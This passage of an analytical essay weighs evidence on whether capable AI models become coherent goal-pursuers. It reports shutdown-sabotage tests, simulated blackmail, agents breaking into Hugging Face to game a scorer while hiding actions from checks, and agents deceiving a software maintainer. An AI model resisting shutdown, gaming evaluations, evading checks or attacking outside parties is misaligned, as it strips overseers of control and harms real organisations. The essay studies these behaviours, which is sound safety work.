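The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Hägele and colleagues found this by grouping questions by reasoning length, and they found the same pattern for the number of actions a model took on SWE-bench. In an extreme case, which they picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time they asked it.

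Models also reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the team compared attempts above and below the median length at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

One explanation is that small mistakes build up over a long chain of reasoning. Another is that only one answer to a question may have a short plausible justification while several have long ones, so longer attempts would end in a wider variety of answers whichever model made them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

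Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved their accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size. For example, if a single answer has a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 32 such answers cuts the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 9%.

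An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its actions in this way. But where a system can try again or check its work, developers can remove variance by using more computation, while the bias remains. A high share of variance is therefore less reassuring in those settings than it first appears.

### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights on MMLU. Larger models had less bias and less variance. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate for all the questions, while variance fell more slowly for the hard ones. The Gemma 3 models followed the same pattern, but the Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

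Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a simple optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The team concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

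This is relevant to the attractor claim because it separates having the right target from being a good optimiser. However, every training example showed an optimiser heading for the correct target. People who worry about misalignment have in mind a model that competently pursues a wrong target, and nothing in the training encouraged the networks to become one.

### Better models with higher error-incoherence

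A model can improve in every respect while its error-incoherence goes up. Suppose a new version of a model has these results:

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 75% |
| New version | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 87.5% |

The new version's error is a quarter of the old version's. Its variance has fallen by about 70%, so its behaviour is much more predictable. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias has fallen by an even larger proportion.

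For a single unit test, the formula makes error-incoherence rise with the pass rate. If a program passes the test with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is 1 − *p*, so error-incoherence, their ratio, is *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 90%. This can't explain why error-incoherence generally rose with length, because models mostly did no better on longer attempts. It might partly explain why error-incoherence rose most steeply for o3-mini on SWE-bench, since o3-mini's score also went up with the number of actions.

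### The dispute over the measure

RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that this measure has little to do with the coherence that matters for AI danger. If a model has a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, nearly all of its error is variance, but we can't tell from that whether it would consistently work against our interests. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this definition. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is random, so an expert at rock-paper-scissors who plays each move a third of the time is as unpredictable as a confused beginner.

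The measure also compares separate attempts, whereas arguments about goals usually concern behavior within a single attempt. An agent that picked a new wrong goal on every attempt and pursued it relentlessly would have high error-incoherence. In the comments, a member of the research team agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They said they had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related.

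RobertM also thought the paper's summary overemphasized cases where larger models were less coherent. In the Gemma 3 results, for example, error-incoherence fell as model size increased for four of the five groups of questions.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that parts of the accompanying blog post had been sloppy, and the team revised it to make clear that the measure describes only the composition of errors. He defended the paper itself, saying he would rather face a model with high variance and low bias, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably vary between copies and over time. He argued that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. He also expects measurements of this kind to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

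His point about schemers holds only if the tests catch them, because a schemer that behaves well in every test makes no errors for researchers to classify. RobertM raises a similar objection. The claim about prediction is stronger, since simple laws fitted to small networks have often held for much larger ones. But those laws describe how much error a model makes. To apply them to the kind of error a superintelligent system would make, we need another bridge assumption, that results from exam questions and networks with a few million weights carry over to systems nobody has built.

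One commenter defended the paper better, arguing that if training gave a system strong general abilities and the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, like those of the CoinRun agent. Mostly inconsistent failures in capable models would then be some evidence that they are not competently pursuing a wrong goal. The inference is reasonable, but exam questions give a model few chances to reveal such a goal. Hägele and colleagues say that they need tasks with clear right answers, which limits what they can learn about hidden or open-ended goals.

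Variance can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that a model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or have values that are wrong for the case at hand. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the model acts. If the model then behaves well, it had probably lost track of the instruction. The post reports no results from this test. Developers have strong commercial reasons to stop models from losing track of instructions, so these errors may become rarer without any change in a model's goals.

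### Ranking 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's stated preferences fit together, which is closer to what the coherence theorems address. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders.

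They then looked for a single scale that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the predicted probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utilities are 1.0 and 0.2, and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer *x* about 79% of the time. When such a scale correctly predicts comparisons that the researchers left out of the fitting, the preferences behave as though they come from one utility function.

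The scale predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles like the one in the money pump. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

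More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with an election. In the tests without stated probabilities, the correlation between a model's MMLU score and its departure from that average was about −0.68.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, and this proportion increased with scale. These results support the claim that models become more like ideal agents as they become more capable, at least in what they say they prefer.

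### What the rankings leave open

Avoiding cycles among these outcomes may not be hard. Almost anyone would rank the asteroid below the kayak, and a model could learn a rough ranking of good and bad things from its training text. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of more capable models resemble one another more closely, which they suspect is because the models learned from much of the same data. If so, larger models may have more consistent preferences simply because they have learned that data better. The attractor argument relies on other causes, such as losses to rivals and self-repair.

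The study also can't settle EJT's objection about incomplete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness, but they don't let the model answer that it has no preference. If a model picks each of two outcomes half the time, it may be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. EJT's test of adding a dollar to one outcome could help distinguish indifference from a gap.

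A common objection to surveys of this kind is that the answers depend on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the comparison was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B", whichever outcomes those letters stood for. They averaged the two orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They argue that models use a fixed letter to express indifference, and the fitted utilities did predict held-out answers better after averaging.

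This is a plausible reading of the pattern, but a model in use gets the options in only one order. Suppose it prefers whichever option is labeled "A" strongly enough to give up a cent for it. A trader who always listed the swap as option A could charge the model a cent to swap one outcome for another, then a second cent to swap back. The averaged utilities would not show this weakness.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether wording mattered for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The utilities before and after these changes were strongly correlated, which is good evidence that the preferences are not just noise. However, the correlation can be strong over a wide range of outcomes even if many preferences between outcomes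 of similar value are reversed.

Larger changes to the question can affect a model's answers more. GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference when asked directly. If it does, a single utility function doesn't explain all its answers.

A prompt can also replace the preferences altogether. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. This fits Christiano's objection that a user may be able to change what a model "wants" by changing the prompt. Further training can change preferences too. After training on about 10,000 example comparisons, a smaller model agreed with a simulated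 citizens' assembly on 90.6% of new comparisons, up from 73.2%.

Larger models had more consistent preferences, but they did not favour power more in general. They tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power, and their ratings of other kinds of power showed no trend with size. They were less favourable to having their own values changed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

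### Keeping to a goal through a long task

Another commenter on RobertM's post found it absurd that more capable models would be less coherent, given that AI companies are competing to build models that can work on one task for longer. The research organisation METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the comparison.

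This is compatible with the finding that errors become less consistent on longer tasks. Suppose a task fails as soon as a model makes one mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693. The second model can do much longer tasks, but its failures may be just as haphazard as the first model's.

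Models now complete tasks lasting several hours, so they "want" something in Soares's sense, as he argued they would. But METR's measure covers one task at a time, so it can't show whether any goal carries over from one task to the next.

### Which arguments the evidence bears on

The findings are compatible because they concern different properties. A model can rank 500 outcomes consistently and still fail at a long software task in a different way each time. Whether models become more coherent as they become more capable therefore depends on the kind of coherence being measured.

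Neither Hägele and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues directly tested the processes that are supposed to push models toward ideal agency, such as training on long tasks. To look for trends, they mostly compared models of different sizes or general ability. A better test would train copies of one model on tasks of increasing length and measure whether their choices became more consistent across unrelated tasks. Developers have trained models much more heavily on long tasks since these two studies, so the results may not describe current systems.

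None of this evidence counts for much against the worst-case reading, because it describes only typical behaviour.

| Study | What it measures | Result | Reading it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein's survey | People's impressions of how coherent various entities are | More intelligent entities ranked as less coherent | Direction: weak evidence against |
| Hägele and colleagues, by length | Share of error that varies between attempts | Higher with longer reasoning and more actions | Literal prediction: some evidence against consistent pursuit of wrong goals in the models tested |
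| Hägele and colleagues, by size | The same | Lower on easy questions, often higher on the hardest | Direction: mixed |
| Hägele and colleagues, imitation of an optimiser | Bias and variance in the final position | Bias fell faster than variance as networks grew | Attractor: little evidence, since training supplied the right target |
| Mazeika and colleagues, pairs and gambles | Whether stated preferences fit one utility function | Better fit and fewer cycles in larger models | Direction: evidence for. Attractor: weaker evidence for, since shared training data may explain it |
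| Mazeika and colleagues, open questions | How often a model names its highest-utility option | Over 60% in the largest models | Direction: evidence for, in words rather than actions |
| METR's time horizon | Length of task completed half the time | Minutes in 2023, hours in 2025 | Direction: evidence for persistence within a task, but not for lasting goals |

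## Whether trained models seek power and resist shutdown

We can't infer how a model will act from its stated preferences. A model that gives a low rating to AI systems gaining coercive power might still work around an order to stop. In 2025, researchers began putting models in situations where they could do this, and in July 2026 AI agents took unsanctioned action against real organisations. These events look like a test of the shutdown theorem, which suggests that agents with varied goals will avoid shutdown and keep their options open. How good a test they are depends on why the models acted as they did.

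### Three explanations of the same behaviour

A model that disables a shutdown script may have worked out that it can't finish its task once the computer is off. Arguments from instrumental convergence rely on this kind of *reasoning about means*. The resistance may instead be a *trained habit*, if training rewarded the model so often for getting past obstacles that it treats a shutdown notice like any other obstacle. Or it may be *imitation* of the training text, in which many people and fictional machines fight for their lives.

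If a model resists shutdown, researchers can investigate why by changing one feature of the situation at a time. They could do the same with a student who keeps writing after an exam ends. She may have calculated that another line is worth a mark, practised for months without a clock, or copied the people around her. If the examiners announce that they will deduct marks for late writing, a student who is calculating will stop, but one who is acting from habit or copying others may not.

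| Change to the test | Reasoning about means | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Compliance if the model's goal ends with the task, resistance if it has a lasting goal | Compliance | Some resistance, because characters in stories want to live anyway |
| The instructions make accepting shutdown part of the task | The same | Compliance if the wording resembles training tasks | Some resistance |
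| The model learns that shutdown is permanent | Little change if its goal ends with the task, more resistance if it has a lasting goal | Little change | More resistance |

The explanations can overlap. Training may reward a model for working out how to achieve a goal, and the goal itself may come from stories. A test can therefore show only which explanation accounts for more of the behaviour.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

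*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes tests by Palisade Research in which each model worked through a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that its computer would shut down. It could leave the remaining problems unsolved, or it could alter the shutdown script and carry on. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs.

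The researchers then gave the models the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given this instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it.

Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that accepted shutdown could not finish its problems. So Schlatter and colleagues wrote clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance. But codex-mini, a coding model, still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished.

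The effects of two other changes are harder to explain by the task alone. o3 resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself", although shutdown would interrupt its work either way. Every model tested resisted substantially more when warned that this was its only copy and that it would never run again. This increase fits imitation or a lasting goal better than concern for a few maths problems, but the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction.

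The models' explanations do not settle the matter. Many acknowledged the sabotage and cited the need to finish the task, but one cited instructions to modify the script, when the actual instructions were the opposite.

### A prompt that reads like a marking scheme

One reader suspected that the models were acting as though a hidden grader would score them at the end. Developers train reasoning models partly on tasks that a computer can grade, so a strong tendency to complete such tasks would be unsurprising. The reader rewrote the prompt as a grading scheme that gave the model points for finishing the user's task or, once it received a shutdown notice, only for allowing the shutdown.

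With this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a line very similar to the "never run again" warning made almost no difference. O4-mini then avoided shutdown in two of 100 runs, and the other two models never did. The reader had refined the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the result for o3 is the fairest test.

The reader concluded that these models have no survival instinct, because a real instinct would not give way whenever the current task required it. A hundred runs can't rule out a weak preference for survival, but they are good evidence against a strong one. They don't show whether the models reason about how to reach a goal or act from habit, because a model that calculates how to earn points would respond to the marking scheme, and so would a model with habits triggered by anything resembling a training task.

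Another commenter pointed out that a model might believe in the grader, or might act as if one existed without believing it, as some people keep doing what a dead relative would have wanted. Only a model that believed in the grader should change its behaviour when given strong evidence that there isn't one.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports similar tests, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested maths problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. On its third request, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown, so complying meant losing the chance to submit. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

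| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown notice arrives | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

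The researchers counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if Gemini only tried to submit early or save its work, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would always work.

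The model's written reasoning suggests that it often misunderstood the situation. In a third of the failures without an advance instruction, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures when the model was told in advance to comply, but 89% of them included the same speculation. The team therefore sees the results as evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions, rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

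The behaviour could still be harmful. Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's own in the same environment, which suggests that developers can't easily tell in advance whether an instruction is clear enough. But the result for shutdown after submission is good evidence against a general drive to survive, because such a drive should persist after the model finishes the maths.

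### Narrow and general reasons to stay on

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that a model that resists shutdown so it can finish its problems is doing exactly what instrumental convergence predicts. The commenter argued that overriding this reasoning with an instruction doesn't show that the reasoning is absent, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help an agent. The commenter also expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks.

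One of the researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists because shutdown would stop the task it has just received. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following were enough to explain the results. The commenter rejected the distinction, arguing that a model would only have to think harder to notice that the same means serve many tasks.

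The commenter is right that narrow reasoning can be dangerous, particularly in an agent whose task lasts for days. But the two kinds of reasoning would lead to different behaviour once the task is over, and the tests provide evidence only for the narrow kind.

### What the theorem adds

We can explain these results without the shutdown theorem. The theorem counts reward functions because it assumes that we don't know the agent's goal. In Palisade's tests, the prompt supplied a goal that shutdown would obviously interfere with, so it doesn't matter how many other goals would also favour staying on.

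The theorem also can't explain why the models differed. They faced the same choice in the same environment, yet o3 usually sabotaged the shutdown and Claude 4 Opus never did. The difference must come from the models, most likely from how their developers trained them.

Codex-mini may have tampered with the shutdown script for an even simpler reason. The reader who wrote the marking scheme noticed that the model often looked through the files around it, which is a good habit in a coding assistant. The shutdown script was the only interesting code in an environment that otherwise contained only easy maths problems. A model that tampered with it for this reason would count as resisting shutdown, even if it had no preference about staying on.

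So when a model does what the theorem predicts, that is only weak evidence that the theorem's assumptions describe it. The results do count against the literal prediction that a capable system will prevent its shutdown whenever it can, because several leading models of 2025 accepted shutdown every time in these tests.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

According to the summary reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" tested 16 models from several developers in simulated scenarios. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals required it. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a person's death. In a simulation Anthropic had described earlier, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being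 shut down.

The same model, Claude 4 Opus, never resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests. A stable goal of staying on should have appeared in both settings, so something about the simulated office must have affected its behavior.

When a scenario makes a harmful act the only way for a model to achieve its goal, the test shows that the model is capable of choosing that act, but not how often it would do so if it had harmless options. A model might also treat such a contrived situation as a story. As evidence against this, Schlatter and colleagues mention that models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. But a model playing a part may also write that the scene is real, so this doesn't rule out imitation.

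Anthropic now favours imitation as the explanation. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company's researchers blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) adds that they thought Claude had most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction. This would explain why Opus 4 tried to preserve itself in a dramatic office scenario but not during a maths exercise.

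In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. This is reassuring about blackmail but doesn't show what caused it, because training against a behaviour can suppress it whatever its cause. A better test of the cause would be to train two copies of a model, one with the stories about hostile AI and one without. The follow-up also describes new failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change, for which science fiction is a less obvious source.

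Some models also protect other models. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on this "peer preservation", which was more common when models knew the scenario included other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human data, since people protect their families and even strangers. Under the shutdown theorem, a model has no reason to save another unless the other is useful to it, so imitation is a more natural explanation. But training models to work together might have the same effect.

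### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' unedited reasoning.

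Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

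METR analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that they seemed more interested in how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked than in stealing solutions to the benchmark. An agent could have several motives. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said that the agents wanted to steal solutions.

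| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the scorer was the main motive. These numbers are rough because AI systems did the classification and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. Those systems were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

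Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating, so they attacked another company to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they had.

The agents in this case clearly reasoned about means. They made plans, divided up the work, and collected credentials that might be useful later, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

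Yet the agents did all this to pass a test, a goal that looks like a product of training. They went to great lengths to disguise their actions from the scorer but seemed unconcerned that it might read their reasoning, which gave them away. An agent planning from scratch would have worried about both. METR suggests that the agents may have learned this difference in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning.

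Other details also suggest that the behaviour was habitual. Researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope of its investigation.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

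Several of these agents volunteered to end their runs or risk crashing because the group wanted information it could get only that way. One had a large budget left but believed it was already disqualified. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it might have reduced the agent's own chance of passing. Both decisions make sense for agents that care about scores, but a drive to survive would not explain the decision to volunteer.

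The shutdown theorem may be consistent with this example, since shutdown is best for some goals and these agents may have had such goals. But the example also shows a problem with the theorem, which treats shutdown as a single state. The world continues after an agent stops, and the agent may care what happens in it. In the earlier case of shutdown and three other end states, shutdown is best for a quarter of reward functions. If the agent distinguishes three possible futures after its own shutdown, and each has an independent reward, some form of shutdown is best for half of reward functions.

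Agents that are each willing to end their own run for the sake of the group could still be hard to control, because switching off one of them may not interrupt what the group is doing.

Ethical concerns sometimes restrained the agents. One refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). In most cases, though, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

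### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a separate incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations.

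Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of each model's rate, because most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

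According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told.

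These findings could reflect either reasoning about how to reach a goal or a habit of trying everything. The agents may also have been imitating hackers, since the challenge gave them a hacker's job and hackers deceive people as part of their work. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world, and an agent that believed it was in an exercise may have been playing a role. The agents did not try to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

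### What the sceptics of 2024 had claimed

Turner's 2024 memo excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. Agents that work on a problem for days are almost certainly such systems, so their behaviour does not refute his conclusion about scheming. It more closely matches his worry about people turning models into agents.

He wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise its reward. That claim also looks weaker now, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned at length about how to get a passing score. An evaluation score is not the reward that changed their weights in training, but it is close enough to fit Christiano's expectation that trained systems might want something correlated with reward.

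None of these events shows that Belrose and Pope were wrong to put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, because none shows a model behaving well in training in order to gain power later. The Hugging Face agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people, whom a schemer most needs to fool. An agent with long-term plans for power would also have had little reason to attract attention by attacking a company for a test score.

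However, the events undermine the idea that only schemers are dangerous. The agents attacked real organisations while pursuing short-term goals that their developers had more or less given them. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that more serious misalignment will become likelier as models get more of their abilities from reinforcement learning on long tasks. It guesses that, without specific safeguards, AI systems able to fully automate AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 25% chance of an AI takeover, but calls its figures very uncertain. The 2026 incidents are consistent with the prediction about reinforcement learning but can't confirm it, because nobody has compared copies of one model that differ only in how much of this training they received.

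## How to set the weight

Researchers can test whether current models resist shutdown, but arguments from ideal agents are mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. To judge those arguments, we need some other guide to how often bridge assumptions hold. The record of deep learning theory is one candidate, and there are reasons for and against using it.

### Whether deep learning theory is the right comparison

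The case for using deep learning theory's record to judge alignment arguments is that both kinds of argument concern systems produced by gradient descent. Both also need an assumption about which of many possible solutions training will find, and deep learning theory did worst on that assumption. If someone infers that a trained system will probably have a certain kind of goal because most possible goals are of that kind, they are making the same sort of guess as the theorists who expected large networks to fail on new data.

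The case against judging arguments about ideal agents by deep learning theory's record is that the two fields answer different questions. Deep learning theory describes how networks learn, while results about ideal agents describe what successful behaviour requires. A strong chess program must avoid losing its queen for nothing, whether programmers wrote its rules by hand or trained a network. Someone with a wrong theory of how networks learn could still predict this. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about world models is of this type because it applies to any agent that achieves enough goals, however the agent came to do so.

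But behaviour is successful only relative to a goal. The chess program protects its queen because it plays to win, and a program trained to lose would give the queen away. The objection therefore applies to claims about what a capable system must know or be able to do, but not to claims about its goals, because training determines those. So the record is a fair comparison for the parts of an argument that concern goals, and a poor one for the parts that concern ability.

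### Three older sciences

Other sciences have reasoned from ideal cases for much longer. Physicists use the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume of a substance both grow without end at constant density. In the theory, only an infinite system can have a perfectly sharp phase transition, but physicists apply the results to finite samples.

Liquid helium provides a very demanding test of the theory. At about two degrees above absolute zero it becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. Near that temperature its heat capacity follows a power law, and the theory predicts the exponent. On Earth, the weight of the liquid raises the pressure at the bottom of the sample and blurs the transition, so Lipa, Nissen and colleagues analysed measurements made in orbit in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point*. The measurements came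 within two billionths of a degree of the transition and showed no blurring. They gave an exponent of −0.0127, between two theoretical predictions of −0.0113 and −0.0146.

The agreement is not perfect, but physicists are arguing about a gap of only roughly 0.13%. A later calculation, described in *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023), puts a related exponent at 0.6718, while the experiment gives 0.6709. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019) reports that the calculation agrees with computer simulations and is inconsistent with the experiment.

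They can also work out how much a sample's finite size matters. Lipa and colleagues estimated that the surface of their sample would shift the exponent by about 0.00003, a tenth of the experimental error. Nobody can similarly estimate how far a trained AI system is from an optimal policy and how much this changes its behaviour.

Biologists have had more mixed results with optimal foraging theory, which assumes that animals collect food as efficiently as possible. Suppose a bird takes two minutes to fly between bushes and finds 10 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 8, 6, 4 and 2. If it leaves each bush after three minutes, it gets 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute. A fourth minute would add only 4 berries, so the bird should leave after three. The general rule, called the marginal value theorem, is that an animal should leave a patch when its rate of intake there falls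 to the average for the whole habitat.

The theorem's qualitative predictions did well. For example, animals generally prefer richer patches of food and stay longer in them. But its numerical predictions were poor. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies that compared animals with the predicted optimum. The animals departed from it in 23 of them, and in 19 they mostly stayed longer than predicted.

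Random mistakes would have gone both ways, so Nonacs concluded that the theorem leaves out something important. He simulated animals that could starve or meet a predator. The longer such an animal has been in a patch without meeting a predator, the safer the patch probably is, and moving on carries its own risk. Under these conditions, animals usually do better by staying longer than the theorem implies. Even some of the theorem's qualitative predictions became unreliable, such as the prediction that animals will leave every patch equally depleted.

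In economics the ideal is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, lists it beside the ideal gas as an idealisation that people know to be false. The gambles in Yudkowsky's puzzle about self-repair directly test whether people fit this ideal. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by ten, which can't change the preference of someone who maximises expected utility. Most people's preference does change, so no utility function fits both of their choices.

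Other predictions of rational choice theory can succeed even when people are not rational. Suppose shoppers each have £12 and divide it at random between apples and bread. On average they spend £6 on apples, which buys six at £1 each but only three at £2 each. So they buy fewer apples when the price rises, as rational choice theory predicts.

These cases don't give us a single success rate for reasoning from ideals. The same foraging theorem was good at predicting which patches animals prefer but bad at predicting when they leave. We therefore have to weigh each argument by the particular property it relies on.

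### Limit properties and limit systems

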